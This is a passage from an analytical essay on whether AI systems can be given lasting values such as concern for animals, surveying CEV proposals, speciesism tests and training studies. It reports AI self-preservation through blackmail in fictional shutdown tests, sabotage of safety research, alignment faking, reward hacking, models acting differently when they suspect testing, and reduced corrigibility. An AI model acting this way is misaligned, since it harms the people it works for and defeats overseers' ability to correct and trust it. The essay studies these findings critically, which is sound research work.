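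Arbital admits that designers could use the first two reasons to leave out everyone but themselves, so the third matters most. That reason depends partly on power, since animals can't fund the project, block it or protest. But young children and uncontacted tribes can't do these things either, and Arbital includes them, partly because they will have to live in the future the system creates. Many animals will have to live in that future too.

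### Whether human wishes would protect everyone else

Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that CEV could leave animals and digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that can have experiences) unprotected. Moret compares CEV to a version that consults only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the system. Either version might turn out well. Men, for example, might want to treat women fairly after enough thought. Most people would still object, because women would depend entirely on men's concern for them. Under CEV, all non-human sentient beings would depend on human concern in the same way.

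Moret thinks animals would be at greater risk than the excluded people. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and they already cause animals immense suffering for small benefits. A civilisation with a superintelligence could also cause suffering on a far larger scale, for example by spreading wildlife to other planets or running detailed simulations whose inhabitants suffer. Digital minds could be especially vulnerable because they would be easy to copy and observers might not know whether they were suffering.

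According to Arbital, a small minority would probably be able to protect animals, since few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence could provide alternatives. This is plausible for farming. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Dickens (2026) expects a superintelligence to find a way to make cheap synthetic meat. He thinks wild animals are a harder case, because people want nature to exist and many animals in it suffer. Those who wanted to relieve that suffering would face strong opposition from people who love wilderness.

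A system that gives small minorities this much influence could also let them threaten everyone else. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, one person chosen at random decides it. Suppose also that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. Failure to agree is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

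to each of the others. They would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% could demand almost everything. Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg in 2023 and agreed that bargaining must not start from such a lottery.

Arbital also considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after reflection, would let others create artificial people and hurt them. It suggests letting the project's contributors reject that result. The system would then try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that show no concern for others. This might work, but the artificial people would still have no say.

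### Giving every sentient being a say

Moret's alternative is sentientist CEV. The system would do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they could think for much longer and in better conditions. Any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient would be included. If people then created a simulation full of suffering, its inhabitants would count as soon as they existed, and the system would almost certainly act to stop their suffering.

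Patel objected to Sutskever's proposal because digital minds would vastly outnumber people, and the same problem arises here. If the system tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create 8 trillion minds that each wanted only to see a certain light stay on, then satisfy almost everyone by leaving the light on. Moret avoids this by having the system consult only the beings that exist when it makes a decision. Those beings would understand the danger and could refuse to let the system create the new minds.

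This stops the system from creating its own voters, but it doesn't stop anyone else from creating them before the system starts. If a company ran 80 billion copies of a digital mind with its own aims, the copies would outnumber humans ten to one. Even without digital minds, existing animals may outnumber people. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. Moret replied to a similar worry that the system would follow what ants would want after reflection, which might be very different from what they want now. That is true, but nobody knows what an ant would want after reflection, or whether an animal that could reflect would still be an ant in any useful sense.

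Moret admits that trying to build such a system could make things worse. A system that valued digital minds would be more likely to create huge numbers of them, and if it measured their suffering wrongly, the result could be worse than if it had ignored them. The attempt could also provoke a backlash from people who want only human wishes to count. His main argument is that even a small chance of astronomical suffering deserves great weight. The same reasoning applies to the accidents he describes, so it doesn't clearly favour his proposal.

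### Whether such a system would override people

A system that gives moral weight to all sentient beings may also act against human wishes even if there aren't large numbers of digital minds. Dickens thinks factory farming is wrong, but he doubts that anyone should build an AI that would ban it, because even a slight error in the AI's goals could be catastrophic.

One reply is that the system can care about animals and still defer to people. Anthropic takes roughly this approach with Claude, whose constitution asks it to weigh the welfare of animals and all sentient beings among other values. Dickens guesses that such a system would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it serves. That makes it safer for people, but it would give animals little more protection than those people chose. He estimates a 70% chance that an aligned superintelligence would be good for animals,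 which is a weighted average of two guesses. He gives 80% if developers find a deep solution such as CEV, which he considers twice as likely, and 50% if present methods turn out to work.

Others appeal to moral uncertainty, the idea that the system should allow for the chance that its moral views are wrong. In the comments on his post, Dickens describes a standard argument that an ethical superintelligence would leave people the Earth even if it thought other minds made better use of resources. The Earth is such a tiny part of the universe that the system would give up very little by sparing it. The argument works if the system can expand into space, but is weaker while the Earth is all it has.

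Uncertainty can also favour the larger group. Suppose a system assigns a 1% probability to the view that each of a trillion digital minds matters as much as a person. If it weights each mind by that probability, the digital minds together count as much as 10 billion people, more than the 8 billion alive. To protect people, the system would also have to limit the influence of any one moral view. Bostrom's parliamentary model does this by giving each view delegates in proportion to its probability and having the delegates bargain. The view that digital minds matter as much as people would then get 1% of the delegates, however many minds there were.

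A limit on unilateral action, like the one Anthropic sets for Claude, would protect people more directly. If the health ministry insisted on spraying, a system with Singer's value could recommend the gene drive or refuse to help, but it couldn't secretly sabotage the spraying.

The objection is also weaker against a system that respects beings than against one that tries to maximise their welfare. A rule against using any sentient being merely as a means doesn't require the system to add up interests, and neither does Regan's theory, so a trillion digital minds wouldn't outweigh an individual by their number. The system would still face conflicts, as the mosquito case shows, but it would have no general reason to replace people with a larger number of more easily satisfied minds.

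### Ranking by intelligence

Another danger, as Hinton's remark about chickens suggests, is that a superintelligence that learnt to value beings by their intelligence would rank humans far below itself. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), which Singer co-wrote, found that text used to train language models reinforces the value placed on "higher" mental capabilities and often describes animals as mindless.

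Some evidence suggests that models have learnt such a ranking. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a choice between two dying patients, only one of whom could have the medicine. They described each patient as a human or a chimpanzee with high or low cognitive capacity, and said that all could suffer equally. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal capacity, every model was indifferent. When the chimpanzee had more, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two were indifferent. Human participants in an earlier study had favoured the human in every such comparison. Nearly all the models also strongly favoured a more capable human over a less capable one, whereas people favoured the more capable human only slightly.

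The descriptions drew attention to cognitive capacity, and the models may have relied on it because they had little else to go on. Jotautaitė and colleagues say it isn't clear whether models would give the same weight to an obviously irrelevant trait if the question emphasised it instead. The result also doesn't show that a model would apply the ranking to itself and its makers.

If a system bases moral weight on intelligence, the danger to people depends on whether it treats intelligence as a minimum requirement or a scale. If every being above a certain level counts equally, a superintelligence has no more moral weight than a person, provided the minimum isn't set above human ability. If moral weight grows with intelligence, a system with a thousand times a person's capacity could count for a thousand people. Singer avoids this problem by giving equal suffering equal weight regardless of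 intelligence, but a machine that could feel a thousand times as much pleasure as a person would raise a similar one. Regan avoids both problems by giving equal value to every subject of a life. Valuing only humans would also protect people, though a system that reflected on its values might question why species should matter when intelligence doesn't.

### How present models treat animals

The rest of the study by Jotautaitė and colleagues suggests that models hold none of the four values consistently. With help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers wrote 1,003 first-person statements, such as one from someone who loves a new pigskin jacket. They asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist (discriminated by species) and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They called statements about fur wrong most often,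 at 49%, and statements about meat least often, at 28%.

The 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because every statement was meant to be speciesist and a model that always answered "speciesist" would have scored 100%. The 34% measures agreement with a contested moral view, since many people see nothing wrong with a leather jacket. A more informative result is that more capable models did not condemn the statements more often. The reasoning model o3-mini came second to last, and successive Gemini models condemned fewer statements. This is weak evidence against the hope that concern for animals will come with intelligence.

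Other tests gave conflicting results. The seven models from the medicine test scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on a questionnaire about attitudes to animals, where higher scores are more speciesist, while Americans averaged about 3.6. Yet when the same models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than American adults or children. Researchers also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but continued without objecting 59% of the time when it was a pig, cow or chicken.

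Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues published AnimalHarmBench in 2025 to test a more practical risk: whether a model's answers could contribute to harming animals. They gave models questions from Reddit and computer-generated questions, and had another model grade the answers. AnimalHarmBench is different from ANIMA, which used to be called the Animal Harm Benchmark, according to *Assert, don't describe* (2026).

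A model's answers to questions may not predict what it does when it can act. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents with tools to search for and buy tickets. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The seven options include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show. The customer never mentions animal welfare. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and scored each model on 156 attempts.

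An agent that picked at random would have avoided harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%. The researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so these results don't show that the models preferred to harm animals. A human travel agent might well have booked a bullfight too, but nobody has tested human agents on these scenarios.

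The models' choices also varied greatly between activities. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid activities when a larger share of the public discussion about them concerned animal welfare. This link is uncertain because there were only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that the models may be repeating common criticisms instead of applying a general concern for animals.

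Brazilek and colleagues then changed the standing instructions so that the agent worked for a travel company that favoured experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, without saying which bookings to avoid. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models could evidently recognise many of the harmful options, but most acted on that knowledge much more often when the company said it cared about such effects.

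## How training puts a value into a model

The travel agents often acted on what they knew about animal welfare only when prompted. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A system with goal alignment tries to do what someone has asked. A system with value alignment holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. An agent that books the bullfight closest to a customer's request may have goal alignment without value alignment.

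Pachocki thinks the main difficulty is generalisation, because as systems become more capable, they encounter situations less like those in their training. He wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

He sorts developers' current methods into two classes. In the first, developers reward behaviour that fits written principles. In the second, they rely on what a model learns from its training text, either by adding documents that encourage good conduct or by steering the model towards the good conduct already in the text. OpenAI works on both, and Anthropic combines them.

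### Rewarding behaviour that fits written principles

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of the rats in a barn where owls nest. The developer has written a principle that the model should point out serious harm the user may have overlooked. The model writes four answers. A second model, the judge, scores them against the principle and gives them 9, 7, 4 and 4 points. The 9 goes to the answer warning that poisoned rats could poison the owls.

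The average score is 6. In one common version of the method, training then makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below that average (here +3, +1, −2 and −2). The developer repeats this with a very large number of prompts.

The principle affects the model only through the scores, so concern for the owls and a habit of pleasing judges earn the same reward. Training also can't reward an answer the model never gives.

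The starting point matters for another reason. Many developers penalise a model for moving far from where it began. If the starting model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*), and that answer earns reward *r*(*y*), the best possible result under the penalty is a model that gives it with probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose good answers earn one point more than bad ones and β is 0.5. Training then divides the odds of a bad answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that started out giving the bad answer half the time ends at 12%, while one that started at 10% ends at 1.5%. Real training runs only approximate this result, but it explains why a developer might want to improve a model's habits before rewarding anything.

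Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early form of this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles, then fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. Next, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and the researchers used those choices to train the system that supplied the rewards.

Pachocki says that rewarding behaviour in this way can work very well in the average case but can be brittle. How well it works depends on how many kinds of situation the judges cover during training and how well the model generalises from them. He notes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went beyond their task and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

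### Anthropic's experiments with its constitution

Anthropic had found a similar problem with its Claude 4 models. Almost all of the models' training in good conduct had consisted of conversations, but customers were starting to use them as agents. In one test with a fictional scenario, the model read emails showing that it was about to be shut down and that the man responsible was having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail him.

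*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix this. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example answers, then averaged how often each version misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Example answers used in training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
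| None of those below | – | 22% |
| Refusals of very similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More refusals of that kind | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training the model on thousands of correct refusals helped surprisingly little. Refusals that explained why the tempting action was wrong worked much better. Training on advice from ordinary conversations was even more efficient, although in those conversations the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do.

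To produce the advice, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write a dilemma for each. Claude then drafted a reply, compared it with the relevant section, and rewrote it to fit better. Without the rewrite, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used example answers because this made experiments quicker, but they report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

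The advice is more reassuring than the refusals because it is very different from the tests. A developer who trains a model on scenarios close to its own tests may fix the model's behavior only in those scenarios, and may also lose the ability to detect the remaining problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

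### Changing what a model has read

The other class of methods trains a model on synthetic documents. A developer decides what the model should come to expect, has a language model write thousands of articles, reports or stories that reflect it, and trains the model on them with ordinary text prediction. These methods need no judge and no example conversations.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the way people write about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

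The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action always had some instrumental appeal, such as helping the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The synthetic documents had described AIs in situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, but the researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
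|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of bad ones. One likely reason is that the AI in the good examples often considers the harmful action and then rejects it, whereas the filtered training text contained almost nothing about such decisions.

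All four models then went through the same training as assistants. When the models were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Developers may be able to get this benefit without starting from scratch, since adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the initial training gave a rate of 15%. Including them throughout gave 13% but took about eleven times as much synthetic text. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

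After training as an assistant, the model whose early training included examples of bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. This result doesn't fit the idea that models simply copy the behaviour in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

The test is also much simpler than real work. Each question had only two answers and in effect asked what an AI assistant would do. A model could score well by learning that the assistants in its training documents choose the decent option, even if this had little effect on how it acts when it has a task to finish. The models were too weak to test as agents. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning and could afford only one training run for each version.

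### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why such documents might work. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, training examples and statements about the assistant in documents are both evidence of what sort of character it is. For example, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, though they had shown it no examples of Pangolin doing so.

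The idea also explains a strange result that researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. Suppose a model starts out 90% sure that its character is decent and 10% sure that it is malicious. Suppose also that a decent programmer would slip in an unrequested security flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability that the character is malicious becomes

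(0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%.

If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on security, either character would write it, so the example would reveal almost nothing about which one did. Experiments support this. When researchers add such a request to the training examples, the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues think training follows this kind of calculation only roughly.

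Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger when training made the model misaligned. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. Training had apparently brought out a character the model had already learned.

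Anthropic has used this idea in its own training. In its fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on playing the character of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, few of which resembled the tests. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But models trained this way still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, as does Claude Opus 4.5.

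Marks and colleagues don't know whether the assistant character explains everything a model does. At one extreme, the network only simulates the assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has alien aims and plays the assistant while that serves them. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a pleasant task and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. This fits neither extreme neatly, because the model's preference was decent but affected words it was writing as the user.

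If the character a model plays explains everything the model does, a developer can instil a value by describing a good character and getting the model to play it consistently. Otherwise, the model could play a kind character and still have aims that the character doesn't share. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after pretraining could give a model such aims, though they saw no sign during 2025 that their theory was becoming less useful.

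Pachocki has a related worry about relying on documents. A model may start with generally good ways of thinking, but if developers then train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn to adjust that thinking to permit whatever achieves them. He suspects this happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but they used tasks that rewarded harmlessness. That training pushed the model in the direction they wanted, so the finding doesn't answer Pachocki's concern. They say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

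### An experiment with concern for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) of the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning tried to instil concern for animals, a value that developers mostly ignore. They chose it partly because other safety training would be less likely to confuse the results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on about 3,000 synthetic documents.

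Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents from a template that combined different institutions, subjects and formats, such as policy memos, news stories and research abstracts. The documents described attention to animal welfare as something competent institutions do because it brings better results, without telling the reader to care about animals. Many also said that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. In a separate comparison, documents that made this link to AI worked better than documents about animal welfare alone, as the persona selection model would predict.

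The documents described invented research, and their template called for "realistic statistics". Brazilek and Tidmarsh reply that models learn even from obviously synthetic text. That may be true, but a more capable model might learn from such documents that its makers are willing to deceive it.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions and answers about animals. They tested both copies with Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), which has 26 questions. One is about how a city could relocate a colony of foxes from a park. Another is a request for help planning to spray 1,200 acres of corn against aphids. It doesn't mention any other animals, so the model has to bring up their welfare itself. A third is about the Klyr, an invented deep-sea creature that a laboratory wants to collect.

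A judge model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 dimensions apply, and the score is the average. The dimensions include whether the answer considers the animals' interests, suggests less harmful alternatives, gives severe harm priority over minor harm, admits uncertainty and takes care with unfamiliar beings. Another is whether the model avoids extending concern to things nobody could reasonably think sentient. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores poorly.

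The model trained on documents did far better at first. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then gave both models ordinary assistant training that had nothing to do with animals.

| Stage | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples, but its list of contributions describes the gains as surviving later training. Both statements have some support because they rest on different comparisons. The lead over the question-and-answer model disappeared, partly because that model's score rose. In another experiment, a model trained on animal documents still led one trained on documents about urban density, by 55.7% to 44.8%, after 5,000 unrelated examples.

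So some of the effect remained, but much of it was gone. Over the 5,000 examples, the document model lost about 25 points while the question-and-answer model gained 11, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that document training was more robust than question-and-answer training. The urban-density model scored 44.8%, so a model can score in the forties without any training about animals.

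The most interesting result came from questions about people, such as how to stop a homeless person from begging outside an office. The model trained on documents about animals answered these more compassionately than the urban-density model, both before and after later training. This suggests that it had learnt something broader than kind phrases about particular species. But there were only a handful of these questions, and some of the answers from before the later training were gibberish.

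The animal model also deferred less to users, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh interpret as a loss of corrigibility. A standard set of questions about corrigibility showed no change, so the evidence is mixed. If the loss is real, it is a small example of how training a model to care can make it harder to control.

The study can't show whether the format or the amount of text made the difference, because one version of the model trained on documents with 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other on answers with only 0.19 million. It tested a single small model, and some experiments used only one training run. The training questions were often leading, but when the researchers rewrote them neutrally, the version trained on documents still scored 7 points higher.

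Nobody has checked the judge's marks against those of human experts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents, so it may favour its own style. Training on Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for Grok's and 38.4% for Claude Haiku's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that Gemini is better at following varied instructions, but a judge that favours its own style would produce the same pattern. In one published example, the judge gave an answer credit for humility partly because it used phrases such as "current scientific consensus", and a model trained on imitation research reports would have picked up many such phrases.

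Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents lasted much better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, think the order of training may explain the difference. The amount of text could also matter, since even the smallest set that Tice and colleagues used had about a hundred times as many tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's.

### Telling a held value from an imitation

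Researchers can tell whether a model holds a value or only imitates it when the two would lead to different choices, and only then. They have most often looked for such cases by testing models in new situations. Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 questions, Kutasov and colleagues trained on advice and tested on actions, and ANIMA includes creatures that don't exist. All three found some generalisation. But Tice and colleagues' held-back questions had the same two-choice format as the rest, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 shows how much a familiar test can miss.

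A stronger test requires the model to give something up to act on the value. The blackmail scenario does this to some extent, because a model that behaves decently gives up its assigned goal and allows its own shutdown. ANIMA doesn't, because a model loses nothing by giving good advice. Brazilek and Tidmarsh offered their models ten points of mathematical reasoning in exchange for two points of compassion. The models refused only about 20% of the time, whether or not they had been trained on the animal documents. Elsewhere the paper reports that the animal-trained models were more reluctant to make such trades, so the result is unclear. The trade was also hypothetical. It would be more informative to give an agent a real task and make the humane option lower its score.

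Models may also behave differently when they think nobody is testing them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores zero on these tests. The newer model could have better values, be better at recognizing tests, or both, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

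Researchers can sometimes work around this by changing a model's internal activity directly. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a particular style only when it believed it was being tested. They then found a change to its internal activity that made it write during tests as it would in ordinary use. They had created this difference in behavior themselves, so they knew what to look for, but a developer checking a new model would not.

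Evidence from inside a model could also help show what it values. Runjin Chen and colleagues found patterns of activity for traits such as malice and flattery, and showed that altering them changes what a model does. A similar experiment could look for a pattern that represents concern for animals, suppress it, and see whether the model starts choosing more harmful options. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may be able to find only the patterns that most resemble human concepts, and could miss other influences. A network playing a kind character would also need some representation of kindness, so finding one wouldn't be enough to show that the model values kindness. The representation would also have to keep guiding the model's choices when a less kind choice would earn a higher score.

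## Whether a trained value survives

A model may lose a value within a year of its developers first testing for it. Developers usually keep training the model, often on tasks that reward something else. Users put it in situations nobody planned for, and a capable enough system might change itself or help build its successor. Any of these could weaken the value or attach it to the wrong things.

### Later training

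Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, asked whether the subject of later training affects how much of a value survives it. They started from a small Llama model midtrained on documents about animals, as in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of general questions and answers, and another on 5,000 programming examples from Magicoder. They kept the other training settings the same.

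They then tested the models with version 2.2 of ANIMA, which has 30 questions in English and 84 in other languages. They also ran a smaller reinforcement learning experiment, using 1,500 prompts and different helpfulness data.

| Training after the animal documents | Score, English questions | Score, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Fine-tuning on helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% |
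| Fine-tuning on coding | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% | – |

Fine-tuning on helpfulness lowered the model's score in English by about 25 points (95% interval 16 to 33). Fine-tuning on coding raised it by 5 points, but the change was not statistically significant, since the data were consistent with anything from a 5-point fall to a 15-point rise. The training examples were all in English, but helpfulness training also lowered scores in other languages, so it changed more than the model's English phrasing.

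One question came from a farmer with several hundred wild horses on his land. The helpfulness model recommended culling and fencing and gave a budget per animal. The coding model also put culling first, but it mentioned that horses are difficult to kill humanely and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness and compassion draw on overlapping parts of the network, so training one disturbs the other, while coding uses mostly separate parts. They didn't look inside the models to check this. A simpler explanation is that Dolly made the model worse in general. Dolly's answers contain known errors, and about one in ten sampled outputs from the helpfulness model was garbled. That model scored 22% on ANIMA's control questions, compared with 56% before the training and 78% for the coding model. The reinforcement learning runs show the same pattern with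 different data, but they used a different reward model for each subject, so they don't isolate the effect of the subject either.

The coding result is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody gave the same coding examples to a Llama model that hadn't been trained on the animal documents. If coding practice makes any model's answers more thorough, it could raise the score even while some of the concern for animals disappears.

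A second benchmark, of general moral reasoning, gave unstable results. In one run, the coding model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness model in English. In another, which also covered Hindi and Malay, the English gap was only 2.8 points and there was no overall difference. Seawell and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Hindi results, where the coding model scored 5.3 points lower. But if the English gap had still been 25.5 points, the coding model would have led by about 6.5 points overall, so the drop in the English gap matters more.

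Seawell and colleagues mention teaching coding before helpfulness to protect the value, but only as an idea to test, because none of their models had both kinds of training. Another reason for caution is that coding halved the score when they taught it through reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily for coding. The study does support testing for a value after every stage, since a developer who tested only after midtraining would have missed all of these losses. The developer could then add cases involving animals to the helpfulness examples, or teach the value again afterwards. Teaching the value last would keep the developer's own training from eroding it, but a customer who fine-tunes the model could still weaken it.

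Larger models have shown similar losses. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up Tice and colleagues' work on documents about well-behaved AIs. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the benefits tended to disappear when OpenAI trained the models to reason, and that more realistic tests showed no clear improvement. The best evidence that such effects can last comes from Kutasov and colleagues, whose documents about Claude's constitution kept their effect through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness.

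### Hard objectives

None of that later training was meant to reward misconduct. Some training rewards it by accident, and the damage can spread far beyond the task.

Jan Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

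Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. The researchers also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader gave only a score, so the model had no malicious text to copy, but it still became misaligned in many of the tests.

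The strength of the effect varies. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment in all four model families tested. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to only 2–5%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied across questions and that the original model's internal activity partly predicted where it would appear. This fits the idea that bad training brings out something the model had already learnt.

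*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that models trained on insecure code presented as educational also gave misaligned answers, at rates of 4.5 to 8%. This result is harder to reconcile with the persona selection model, which implies that such code should be harmless. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the educational code led to more misaligned answers than ordinary insecure code.

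Few developers would deliberately teach a model to write insecure code, so reward hacking is a more likely source of trouble. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learnt to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious people, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

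In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the spread from cheating to wider misalignment in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would blackmail someone to prevent closer monitoring and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learnt to cheat became more misaligned, but those trained on a version with the loopholes closed did not, so closing loopholes is the obvious remedy when developers can find them.

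Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but because it has permission, it is less likely to act like a bad character elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this the most reliable of the remedies they tried. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learnt to cheat.

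The remedy does not always work. A team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a clearer success with two small models, which cheated almost all the time under the training prompt and hardly ever without it. But the experiment measured only cheating, so it did not show whether other misconduct had spread.

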